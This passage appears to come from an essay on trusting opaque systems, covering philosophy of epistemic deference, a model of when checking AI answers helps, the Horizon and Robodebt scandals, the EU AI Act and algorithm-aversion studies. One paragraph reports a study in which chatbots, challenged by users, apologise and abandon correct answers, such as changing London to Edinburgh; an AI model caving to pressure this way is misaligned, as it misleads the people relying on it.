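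Opacity does not directly affect accuracy. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) use this point to defend simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They argue that scientists may trust a simulation if they have good reason to think it gives correct results most of the time. Tests, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge can provide that reason, even if no one has followed the calculation. On this view, Hardwig's chain can also end with the people who tested the system.

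The view fits simulations better than chatbots. Scientists who write a climate simulation choose its equations and know which physical laws the equations represent, whereas nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. A simulation also has a fairly narrow job, so it makes sense to ask how often it is right. A chatbot may give the correct date for the fall of the Bastille and then invent a court case, so its overall accuracy is of little use to a lawyer. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind a single answer can be described as answering questions, answering legal questions or answering questions about Belgian tenancy law. The success rate may be very different for each description, and reliabilists have to say which one counts.

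People also need more than reliability. Hila predicts that people who settle for reliably correct answers will lose the incentive to understand them, and that society will then produce less of the knowledge that language models pass on. Coeckelbergh (2025) points out in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that people who act on an output they cannot explain do not know the reasons for their actions, which makes it harder to take responsibility for them. A loan officer whose system is right 99% of the time still cannot tell an applicant why the bank turned him down. These are serious problems, but they don't show that the answers are wrong or that believing them is irrational.

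Epistemic surrender involves ceasing to question, which C. Thi Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes as an ordinary and necessary form of trust. To trust something in his sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope this way, and many people trust search engines and online calendars similarly. Nguyen thinks we have to do this because our limited minds cannot keep everything under review. He also warns that it leaves us very vulnerable when the things we trust fail.

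The climber can stop thinking about her rope because she has already decided it will hold, perhaps after inspecting it on the ground. P22 had not decided whether the AI was reliable and was still thinking about it, so in Nguyen's sense P22 relied on the AI without trusting it. Other users may have stopped thinking about errors altogether. Any who have do trust the AI, but whether they should is a separate question.

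Trust can also be partial. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, which involves setting aside one's own reasons. Jäger replies that people can lower their guard without dropping it completely.

### Treating AI as an authority

Rico Hauswald (2025), in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, argues that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, although some philosophers think that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. His argument, as *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* summarises it, is that the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference all resemble those found with human authorities. If he is right, the debate about preemption also applies to machines.

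In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange agrees that some AI systems may qualify as authorities, but thinks that preemption is riskier with them than with people. Users who know how often a system succeeds may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account, as Constantin and Grundmann assume of authorities in general. A patient can ask the dermatologist whether she considered the new drug, but users of an opaque system may have no way to find out. Lange also describes a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a system's unexplained diagnosis. If the diagnosis came from a human colleague, she could often reconstruct some of the thinking behind it, but the system gives her only a verdict.

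Lange's third worry is that AI systems can shape what people see and believe without showing the usual signs of error, such as hesitation or self-doubt. This is too strong a claim about chatbots, which often express doubt and apologise, but their apologies are a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged their answers. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those stuck to the original claim. The paper also gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, then apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh because the user called it false.

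Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they should defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four exceptions applies. For example, a radiologist who uses an AI system to read chest X-rays should not defer to it if the patient is a child and the developers validated it only on adults, if it has been missing the same kind of fracture all month, or if an equally reliable colleague disagrees with it. She also should not defer if she has evidence that the system has plausibly not taken into account, such as the patient's admission that he swallowed a coin.

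Lange argues that this would keep experts in practice and give people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to oversee AI. It would also explain why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. He thinks few current systems meet the standard for an authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

When none of the exceptions applies, Lange's radiologist accepts the AI's answer, just as she would if she followed Zagzebski. The main difference is that she keeps looking for exceptions, which takes skill and attention. The last exception is especially hard to apply, because she can only guess what went into an opaque system's answer. Lange's account therefore suits experts better than beginners. P22's team, for example, had few independent reasons to weigh against the AI's code and might not have recognised a recurring error.

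### When checking makes answers worse

Raz and Lange disagree about whether people should keep using their own reasons when a source is more reliable than they are. Simple arithmetic settles part of the disagreement. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that a checker corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the checker wrongly overturns. The accuracy after checking is

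p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

If the AI is right with probability p, checking its answers raises accuracy only if the gain from corrected errors, (1 − p)c, is greater than the loss from overturned right answers, pf. Suppose the checker corrects half of the errors (c = 0.5) and overturns one right answer in twenty (f = 0.05), and the AI gives 10,000 answers.

| | AI is right 90% of the time | AI is right 99% of the time |
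|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 500 | 50 |
| Right answers overturned | 450 | 495 |
| Right answers after checking | 9,050 | 9,455 |
| Accuracy after checking | 90.5% | 94.55% |

The checker improves the less accurate system slightly and makes the more accurate one much worse. When a system's accuracy is above the break-even point of c/(c + f), or about 0.909, this fairly careful checker would get more answers right by leaving them alone.

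The result at 90% is a problem for the track-record argument. Raz held that people reach an authority's level only by letting its judgment preempt their own altogether, but here the checker ends up more accurate than the AI. Even someone who is less accurate than the AI on her own, say right only 70% of the time, can improve on its answers if she overturns one only when she has good evidence against it.

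The break-even point is sensitive to f. If the checker overturns only one right answer in 200, the break-even point rises to about 0.99. If she never overturns a right answer, any error she corrects is a gain, however accurate the AI is. A programmer who rejects code only when it plainly fails to run will almost never overturn a right answer.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. At 99% accuracy, the checker overturns 9.9 right answers for every error she corrects, so checking is still worthwhile if missing an error does more than about ten times as much harm as overturning a right answer. A missed cancer could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

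The argument also uses an average value of p, but a user needs the value for the case at hand. Suppose that 80 of the more accurate system's 100 errors fall among 400 unusual cases, so that it is right about only 80% of them. If the checker reviews only those 400, she corrects 40 errors and overturns 16 right answers, which raises overall accuracy from 99% to 99.24%. Checking every case would lower it to 94.55%. But she has to know which cases are unusual, which can be hard with a system she cannot follow.

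The developers may also have measured p on tasks that differ from the user's. A system that answers 99% of exam questions correctly may do much worse with a real patient who describes the symptoms badly and leaves half of them out.

The value of c may also change. Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill to catch mistakes. If the checker eventually corrects only 20% of errors, the break-even point falls to 0.8, and she should stop checking even the system that is right 90% of the time. As her skill declines, deferring becomes more reasonable, which gives her even less practice.

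The most serious omission is that someone has to notice when p falls. Suppose that an update reduces the AI's accuracy from 99% to 85%. Checking with the original values of c and f would now raise accuracy to 88.25%. But if everyone had sensibly stopped checking at 99%, perhaps nobody would find out. People can reduce this danger by checking a sample of answers and recording their disagreements without changing the answers, which takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

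### Warranted deference

A person can reasonably stop questioning a system she cannot follow if she has grounds for thinking it reliable on similar questions, and no good reason to think she could improve on its answers by checking them, taking into account the harm that different errors would do. She may get her grounds for thinking it reliable from other people, as Hardwig's patient does.

Reliance is also reasonable only when there is no clear sign that something has gone wrong. Jäger takes an example from Zagzebski in which a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient needs no medical training to stop deferring to that doctor. Grundmann adds that laypeople can look for logical mistakes, disagreement among authorities and conflicts with what other fields have established. And someone, not necessarily the person who defers, must be able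 to notice if the system gets worse.

Someone may meet all these conditions by luck and still have surrendered, if they would not start asking questions again when one of the conditions failed. A patient who defers to her doctor because of his record has a reason to reconsider when the record gets worse. People who stopped questioning a system because it seemed too complex to challenge have no such reason, since it will seem just as complex after it starts making mistakes.

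## The argument that institutions, not awe, silence challenges to computers

Some people keep questioning a computer and lose anyway. Lee Castleton ran a post office in Bridlington. In early 2004 the branch's accounting system began to show cash shortfalls, and he rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about them. The Post Office suspended him, sued him for about £26,000 and won in 2007. The judge held that Castleton, who represented himself, had to show that the accounts were wrong because he had signed them, and concluded that the system had been working properly in all material respects. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

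Castleton made 91 phone calls, so he can hardly be said to have surrendered. His case supports the explanation that computer errors survive because rules, burdens of proof and incentives protect the output from people's objections, not because nobody objects. Weizenbaum's organisations, which keep acting on programs that nobody understands, also fit this explanation.

### What Horizon did

Castleton used Horizon, a system that the Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office began installing in 1999. It recorded each sale, benefit payment and cash delivery, and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract, counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt.

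Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015 someone at a branch in Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so they pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records now showed a total of £32,000 delivered, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Horizon had no button for disputing a false shortfall. A subpostmaster could cover it from her own savings, or she could sign accounts stating that the money was there, which is the crime of false accounting. If she did neither, she could not keep trading normally and risked suspension. The helpline told many callers that nobody else was having such problems.

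Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for correcting a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid prison, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. One of its lawyers had written beforehand that the Post Office would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

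The Post Office could do this because English law lets organisations bring their own prosecutions. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the evidence. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 went to prison.

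Their complaints were public for much of that time. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, and others formed an action group that September. The prosecutions went on for years afterwards.

### What the judge and the inquiry found

In 2017 more than 500 subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court in *Bates v Post Office*. In March 2019, in the first of two main judgments that year, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the contracts did not require subpostmasters to cover every shortfall whatever its cause, and that the Post Office had to show they were responsible for a real loss. The Post Office applied to have him removed for apparent bias, and failed.

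In December he ruled that the original Horizon software, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. He found its replacement, Horizon Online, only slightly better in its first years. He compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change a branch's transactions remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

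The claimants won because they had obtained Fujitsu's records. Their expert worked through the company's log of known errors and thousands of internal reports by its engineers, and matched bugs to branches. Horizon was no simpler than it had been at Castleton's trial, but the claimants had documents, an expert and commercial funding, all of which Castleton had lacked. City AM reports that the Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office had spent over £100 million fighting the case.

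In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable accounting system as proof of a loss, and had in effect sought to reverse the burden of proof. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a 2024 Act of Parliament quashed a further 611 convictions.

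Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, heard 298 witnesses in a public inquiry and published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers compensation and the harm to victims, including a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of Horizon. He also found that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the original system could make errors. City AM quotes his conclusion that managers at the two companies "maintained a fiction" that the data was accurate.

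The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters here, because someone who knew was not showing epistemic surrender. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) described the first volume as a fraction of the inquiry, with a more substantial report to come. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

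### The presumption that computers work

English law once required prosecutors to show that their computers had worked properly. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the section.

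This was a nuisance in ordinary cases. In one, a breath-testing machine's clock was wrong by more than an hour, and the dispute over whether its alcohol reading was still admissible reached the House of Lords. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It accepted that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in entering data. It also thought that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to examine and certify.

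Parliament repealed the section in 1999, just as Horizon was reaching branches. The courts then applied the common law presumption that a computer was working properly until someone produced evidence that it was not.

In theory the presumption is weak. A defendant only has to show that the computer may have failed, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. Few subpostmasters managed to show even that much, and following one case through helps explain why.

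1. The prosecutor produces Horizon records showing that £20,000 is missing.
2. The court presumes that Horizon was working, so the defendant needs some evidence that it may not have been.
3. All she has is the shortfall, which would look the same whether the cause was theft, a typing mistake or a bug.
4. The error logs and the full transaction data are at Fujitsu, so she asks the prosecution for them.
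5. The prosecution asks what fault she is looking for, and she cannot say without seeing the logs.
6. The shortfall stands as a real loss, and she has to explain where the money went.

Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* also argues that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Even an accountant who understood software perfectly would have faced the same obstacle. Cost added to the difficulty, since Fujitsu's contract allowed the Post Office only a limited number of requests for full transaction data each year before it had to pay extra.

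The presumption is also a poor guide to disputed cases, because software that is nearly always right can still cause most of the shortfalls that reach an investigator. Suppose that 10,000 branches submit accounts every month and the software gets 99.9% of them right. That leaves 120 wrong accounts a year. If each of those shows a false shortfall, and 60 people a year steal from their tills, then software errors cause two thirds of the unexplained shortfalls. In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert argued that because there were so many transactions, bugs were unlikely to explain any particular claimant's losses. Fraser rejected this argument.

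The presumption was only part of the problem. Prosecutors already had a legal duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose. If it had obeyed the rules, many defendants would have had the evidence to rebut the presumption. Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, did contest Horizon's reliability at her 2010 trial, with her own expert. The Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer to defend the system, the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

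### Where reform stands in 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025, and summed up the current law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to leave out breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. These limits are practical, because if Parliament simply restored section 69, prosecutors might have to show that the phone behind every text message was working properly.

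Lawyers and academics have criticised both the old law and the new. The Law Society asked for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure, according to New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025). The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date, because police now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. Asking whether a face-matching program was "operating properly" makes little sense when one that is operating properly still sometimes picks the wrong person.

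Members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption on 10 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. That rule would have helped Misra more than Hamilton, who pleaded guilty and so never put Horizon's reliability to a jury.

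Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. She had written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice had not ground to a halt in either country. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Beamish, another campaigner, suspected the government had put the problem in the "too hard to deal with" category. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister's reply.

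The committee that writes those rules took up the subject on 1 May. Its agenda (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) lists an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility", which falls well short of abolishing the presumption. The committee signed new amendments to the rules on 12 June, but the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), do not mention computer evidence. They do record the committee's view that it cannot use its rules to decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the committee may be unable to remove it even if it wants to.

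American rule-makers have considered putting the burden on the party that offers computer evidence. A draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) would require a party who offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts. The committee was still reviewing the draft in May 2026.

The British government wants police to use AI to sort through the millions of files in large investigations and identify what the defence should see. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* quotes a criminal lawyer, Rebecca Smart, who fears a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed outputs as unchallengeable. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that prosecutors would be relying on technology they did not build and may not fully understand. A future subpostmaster might then depend on AI to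 find evidence that another computer system was faulty. If the AI marked that system's error log as irrelevant, she would probably never learn that the log existed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of whether complexity is the main obstacle to challenging computers, because it relied on simple division. If complexity were the main obstacle, people should have found the scheme easy to overturn.

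From 2015 the Australian government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. For example, a woman might be unemployed for half the year, claim benefits and correctly report no income, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the other half. The system would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, calculate that she had claimed too much and send her a debt notice.

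The mistake was simple enough for a schoolchild to find, and many recipients found it, but the government had made them responsible for proving it. Officials had previously asked employers for payslips when the figures did not match. Now recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier, and anyone who could not was liable to get a debt based on the average.

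Even successful challenges did little to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging income did not prove a debt. An appeal would have produced a more authoritative ruling, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients generally could not find them. The government conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. By then the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

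A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal went ahead without a change in the law. The officials involved could all do the arithmetic, and the government was relying on more than A$1 billion in savings.

Robodebt shows that institutions can defend a wrong output even when the system that produced it is not complex. Capture, the accounting program that some post offices used before Horizon, may show the same on a smaller scale. Beamish described it in the March debate as a stand-alone program that ran from floppy disks and got its sums wrong. The Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction and, in his view, still arguing that the computer cannot be wrong.

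But neither case rules out that complexity matters. Robodebt lasted about four years, and the prosecutions based on Horizon about sixteen. Lawyers and journalists could explain Robodebt's error much more easily than Horizon's, which may be part of the reason the scheme ended sooner, but it is hard to tell from only two cases that differ in many other ways.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses both the psychology of people who use AI systems and the power to overrule those systems. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, welfare decisions and some police work, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

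A warning about bias would have done little to prevent Robodebt, because officials had received legal advice that the method was wrong. Article 26 of the Act is more relevant to institutions. It requires organisations using high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Without that authority, an overseer who spots an error can do no more about it than a helpline operator who believes the caller.

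Both articles also concern the organisation's own staff. Castleton was subject to the system's results, and no overseer inside the Post Office stood to lose £26,000 as he did. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system, but an explanation is far less than access to the error logs.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a law amending the Act entered into force that July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

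### Who did not understand, and who did not look

The institutional argument is strongest when the people defending a computer's output understand it well enough to doubt it. Several people in the Horizon record fit this description, but not all do.

The clearest evidence comes from the weeks before Misra's trial, when staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that had produced wrong figures at about 40 branches. Their notes list the risks of letting the bug become widely known: branches might lose confidence in Horizon, the news might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its data, and branches might use it to blame Horizon for later discrepancies. The people who wrote the notes understood the problem and saw reasons to keep quiet about it. After Misra's conviction, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from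 joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, and that it should not use him as an expert again. Clarke did not need to read Horizon's code to see this. He compared what the engineer had told courts with what the engineer had told Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired to review the system. The Post Office stopped relying on the engineer, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people already convicted in its prosecutions, and in 2015 it dismissed Second Sight.

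Others do seem not to have understood the technology. Stephen Bradshaw, who investigated subpostmasters, told the inquiry that he was not technically minded and had relied on assurances from above that Horizon was sound. Paula Vennells, chief executive from 2012 to 2019, testified that a Fujitsu executive had told her the system was like Fort Knox. Both accounts are self-serving, since witnesses who did not know about the faults are easier to excuse, but they may still be partly true. The evidence on Vennells is mixed. In 2013 she asked for a less emotive word than "bugs" and settled on "anomalies", so she knew by then that the system had some faults.

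The institutional argument is hardest to apply to judges, jurors and defence solicitors, who gained nothing from Horizon being right. Some may have thought a national computer system too complicated to argue with. But the prosecution had also told them it was reliable, and the law required them to presume it was. People with no feelings about computers could have reached the same verdicts given the same evidence and legal presumption.

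Awe and institutional rules also reinforce each other. One reason the Law Commission's report gave for dropping section 69 was that nobody could examine the workings of a modern computer. That looks a lot like epistemic surrender, except that the Commission made the decision once, on behalf of every court in England and Wales. Later judges did not have to be in awe of Horizon to accept its evidence, because the presumption already applied. Each conviction then made Horizon look more reliable, which gave the next defendant's solicitor another reason to recommend a guilty plea.

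Access to the records was enough to break this loop for Horizon because a bug in ordinary software leaves traces that an expert can find, but it may not be enough for evidence from AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Hamwee told the Lords in March that she had often wondered how it would feel to go to prison on evidence that "could not be explained". A defendant facing a neural network's output could obtain every file the developer holds and still find no faulty line of code. The defendant's expert would have to show how often the system errs in similar cases, and the court would have to accept that as a reason for doubt.

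## Whether failing to understand a system raises or lowers trust in it

Most of the judges and jurors who accepted Horizon's figures did not understand the software, but it is hard to tell whether this made them more or less willing to trust it. People who cannot tell which wild mushrooms are poisonous usually pick none. If people treat machines they don't understand the same way, they will rarely surrender to one, because they will avoid using it. Psychologists have found evidence that failing to understand a system can raise trust and that it can lower it.

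### Losing faith after seeing an error

Statistical formulas usually forecast better than human experts, but people often choose the expert anyway. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The best-known experiments on it are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

In the first experiment, volunteers played admissions officers at a business school. They read the files of real past applicants and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. The experimenters told them that a statistical model could make the same predictions and that thoughtful analysts had built it from the records of hundreds of students. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. A second group made 15 predictions of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would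 determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the volunteers, but people who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. This held across five studies with about 2,400 people. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who loses 20 minutes by leaving the usual route will think little of it, but may stop trusting a satnav whose directions cause the same delay.

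These results are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they look. Volunteers in every group knew equally little about how the model worked, so a lack of understanding cannot explain why only some groups avoided it. The groups that avoided it had seen it make mistakes. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that in one of the studies, people who got no feedback preferred the unexplained model to a human.

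Dietvorst's volunteers saw the right answer immediately after each prediction, which is rare outside a laboratory. A tenant who asks a chatbot about eviction law may not learn for months, if ever, that the answer was wrong. Algorithm aversion therefore protects people best when a system's errors are easy to see.

### Seeming harder to understand than a person

Two other groups of researchers came closer to testing whether people distrust what they do not understand. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared a computer program with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a blog post quoting a *Forbes* article about the research. The program predicted better than strangers, friends or family. People were still reluctant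 to rely on it, partly because they thought the way a human recommends jokes was easier to understand.

In 2021 Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge reported similar reluctance about medical AI. Their participants believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them less willing to use the algorithm. But much of their supposed understanding of doctors was an illusion, which became apparent when they had to explain how a doctor decides. Most patients cannot say how a dermatologist recognises a melanoma, but they feel they could because the dermatologist is a person and they know roughly what it is like to look at something and make a judgment. Brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it.

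These studies support the sceptics, because they found that people are less willing to use an algorithm when they feel they do not understand it. Their willingness depended on how well they thought they understood, since the participants were comparing a machine they knew they did not understand with a person they wrongly thought they did. A chatbot may benefit from the same illusion of understanding. It writes in the first person, gives reasons and apologises, so people may feel they understand it much as they feel they understand a doctor, although its workings are far more obscure than those of a joke recommender. ELIZA's users seem to have made this mistake in the 1960s.

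### Preferring the algorithm

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. It is the opposite of algorithm aversion, but the two sets of findings are compatible because their participants mostly did not see how accurate the advice had been. People may trust an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it fail.

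Appreciation is a long way from surrender. Researchers measure how far people follow advice by the weight they place on it:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

Someone who estimates 800, receives advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50%. A weight of 100% means replacing one's own estimate completely. Haubitz and colleagues report that Logg's participants gave algorithmic advice an average weight of between 34% and 52%, depending on the task, so they still gave their own estimates about half the weight or more.

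Haubitz and colleagues also tested directly whether an algorithm's complexity affects how much people rely on it. They showed 509 online workers the sales of ten products over ten periods and asked them to forecast the next period. The workers then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but the researchers described the algorithm differently to three groups. They told the first group only that an algorithm had calculated the forecasts. They told the second that it averaged the last ten periods, and showed the formula. They told the third that it was a neural network, and explained the basic principles and the calculations. All three descriptions were true because the researchers had chosen cases in which the average and the network gave the same forecasts.

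| Description of the algorithm | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 |
| Average of past sales | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 |
| Neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 |

People who were told about the average understood the algorithm best but followed it least. Following it less made their forecasts worse, because sales in the experiment varied randomly around a fixed level and the average was the best available forecast. If they had adopted the advice, their average error would have been 66.

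The workers also rated whether the algorithm was too simple or too complex for the job. The more they thought it too simple, the less they followed it, but thinking it too complex made no significant difference. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) call this relationship a plateau curve in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, the published version of the research. Reliance rises until an algorithm seems complex enough for the task, and then it levels off.

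This counts against both views. People who found the algorithm too complex should have relied on it less if failing to understand a system makes people distrust it, or more if it makes them stop questioning it. Understanding alone does not predict reliance either, because the people who knew about the network understood more than those who knew nothing, and relied on the advice slightly more.

Disappointment did matter. When Logg's team asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described a set of mathematical equations and only 14% a single formula or piece of logic. An average may disappoint people who expect something sophisticated. A more sensible reason to discount an average is that it may seem to add nothing new. A worker who has just made a forecast from ten sales figures may think this about their average, whereas a neural network might have detected something the worker missed.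 On this reading, people trust an algorithm more when they don't understand it because they can't rule out that it has detected something they missed. Sperber's readers give an obscure philosopher the same benefit of the doubt.

People do not seem to know that an explanation can make them less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 students whether they would want to know how an algorithm arrived at its advice, and 95% said yes. Yet when the researchers gave the students advice about which spare parts to stock, those who got an explanation of the simple method behind it followed the advice less often than those who did not.

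### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that ignorance makes AI attractive. Most people expect the opposite. In an online survey of 301 people, 64% thought that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% thought they would want to use it less. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

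Tully and colleagues measured knowledge with two multiple-choice tests. They wrote the first, which has 25 questions, with help from data scientists and programmers. It covers what training data is for and where a web service stores data kept "in the cloud", among other topics. Some questions have little to do with AI, such as one about who may not see a patient's records under American privacy law. For the second test, Tully and colleagues had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT write questions on 17 skills that earlier researchers had identified as the core of AI literacy. Test-takers have to know, for example, that a basic calculator does not run on AI, that supervised machine learning uses labelled data, and that time travel is not a likely future use of AI.

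Study 1 compared 27 countries. Each country's AI talent score came from an existing index based on data such as job titles and online courses, and its attitudes came from an Ipsos survey in late 2021. In countries with more talent, fewer people agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in countries with twice the talent score, or under four points lower after adjusting for differences in human development. This is weak evidence about individuals, since a country can have many programmers while the rest of its public knows nothing about programming.

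The other six studies tested individuals. The last column of the table shows how much the outcome changed with each additional right answer on the test.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Change per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to have a chatbot write assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
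| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four statements about AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

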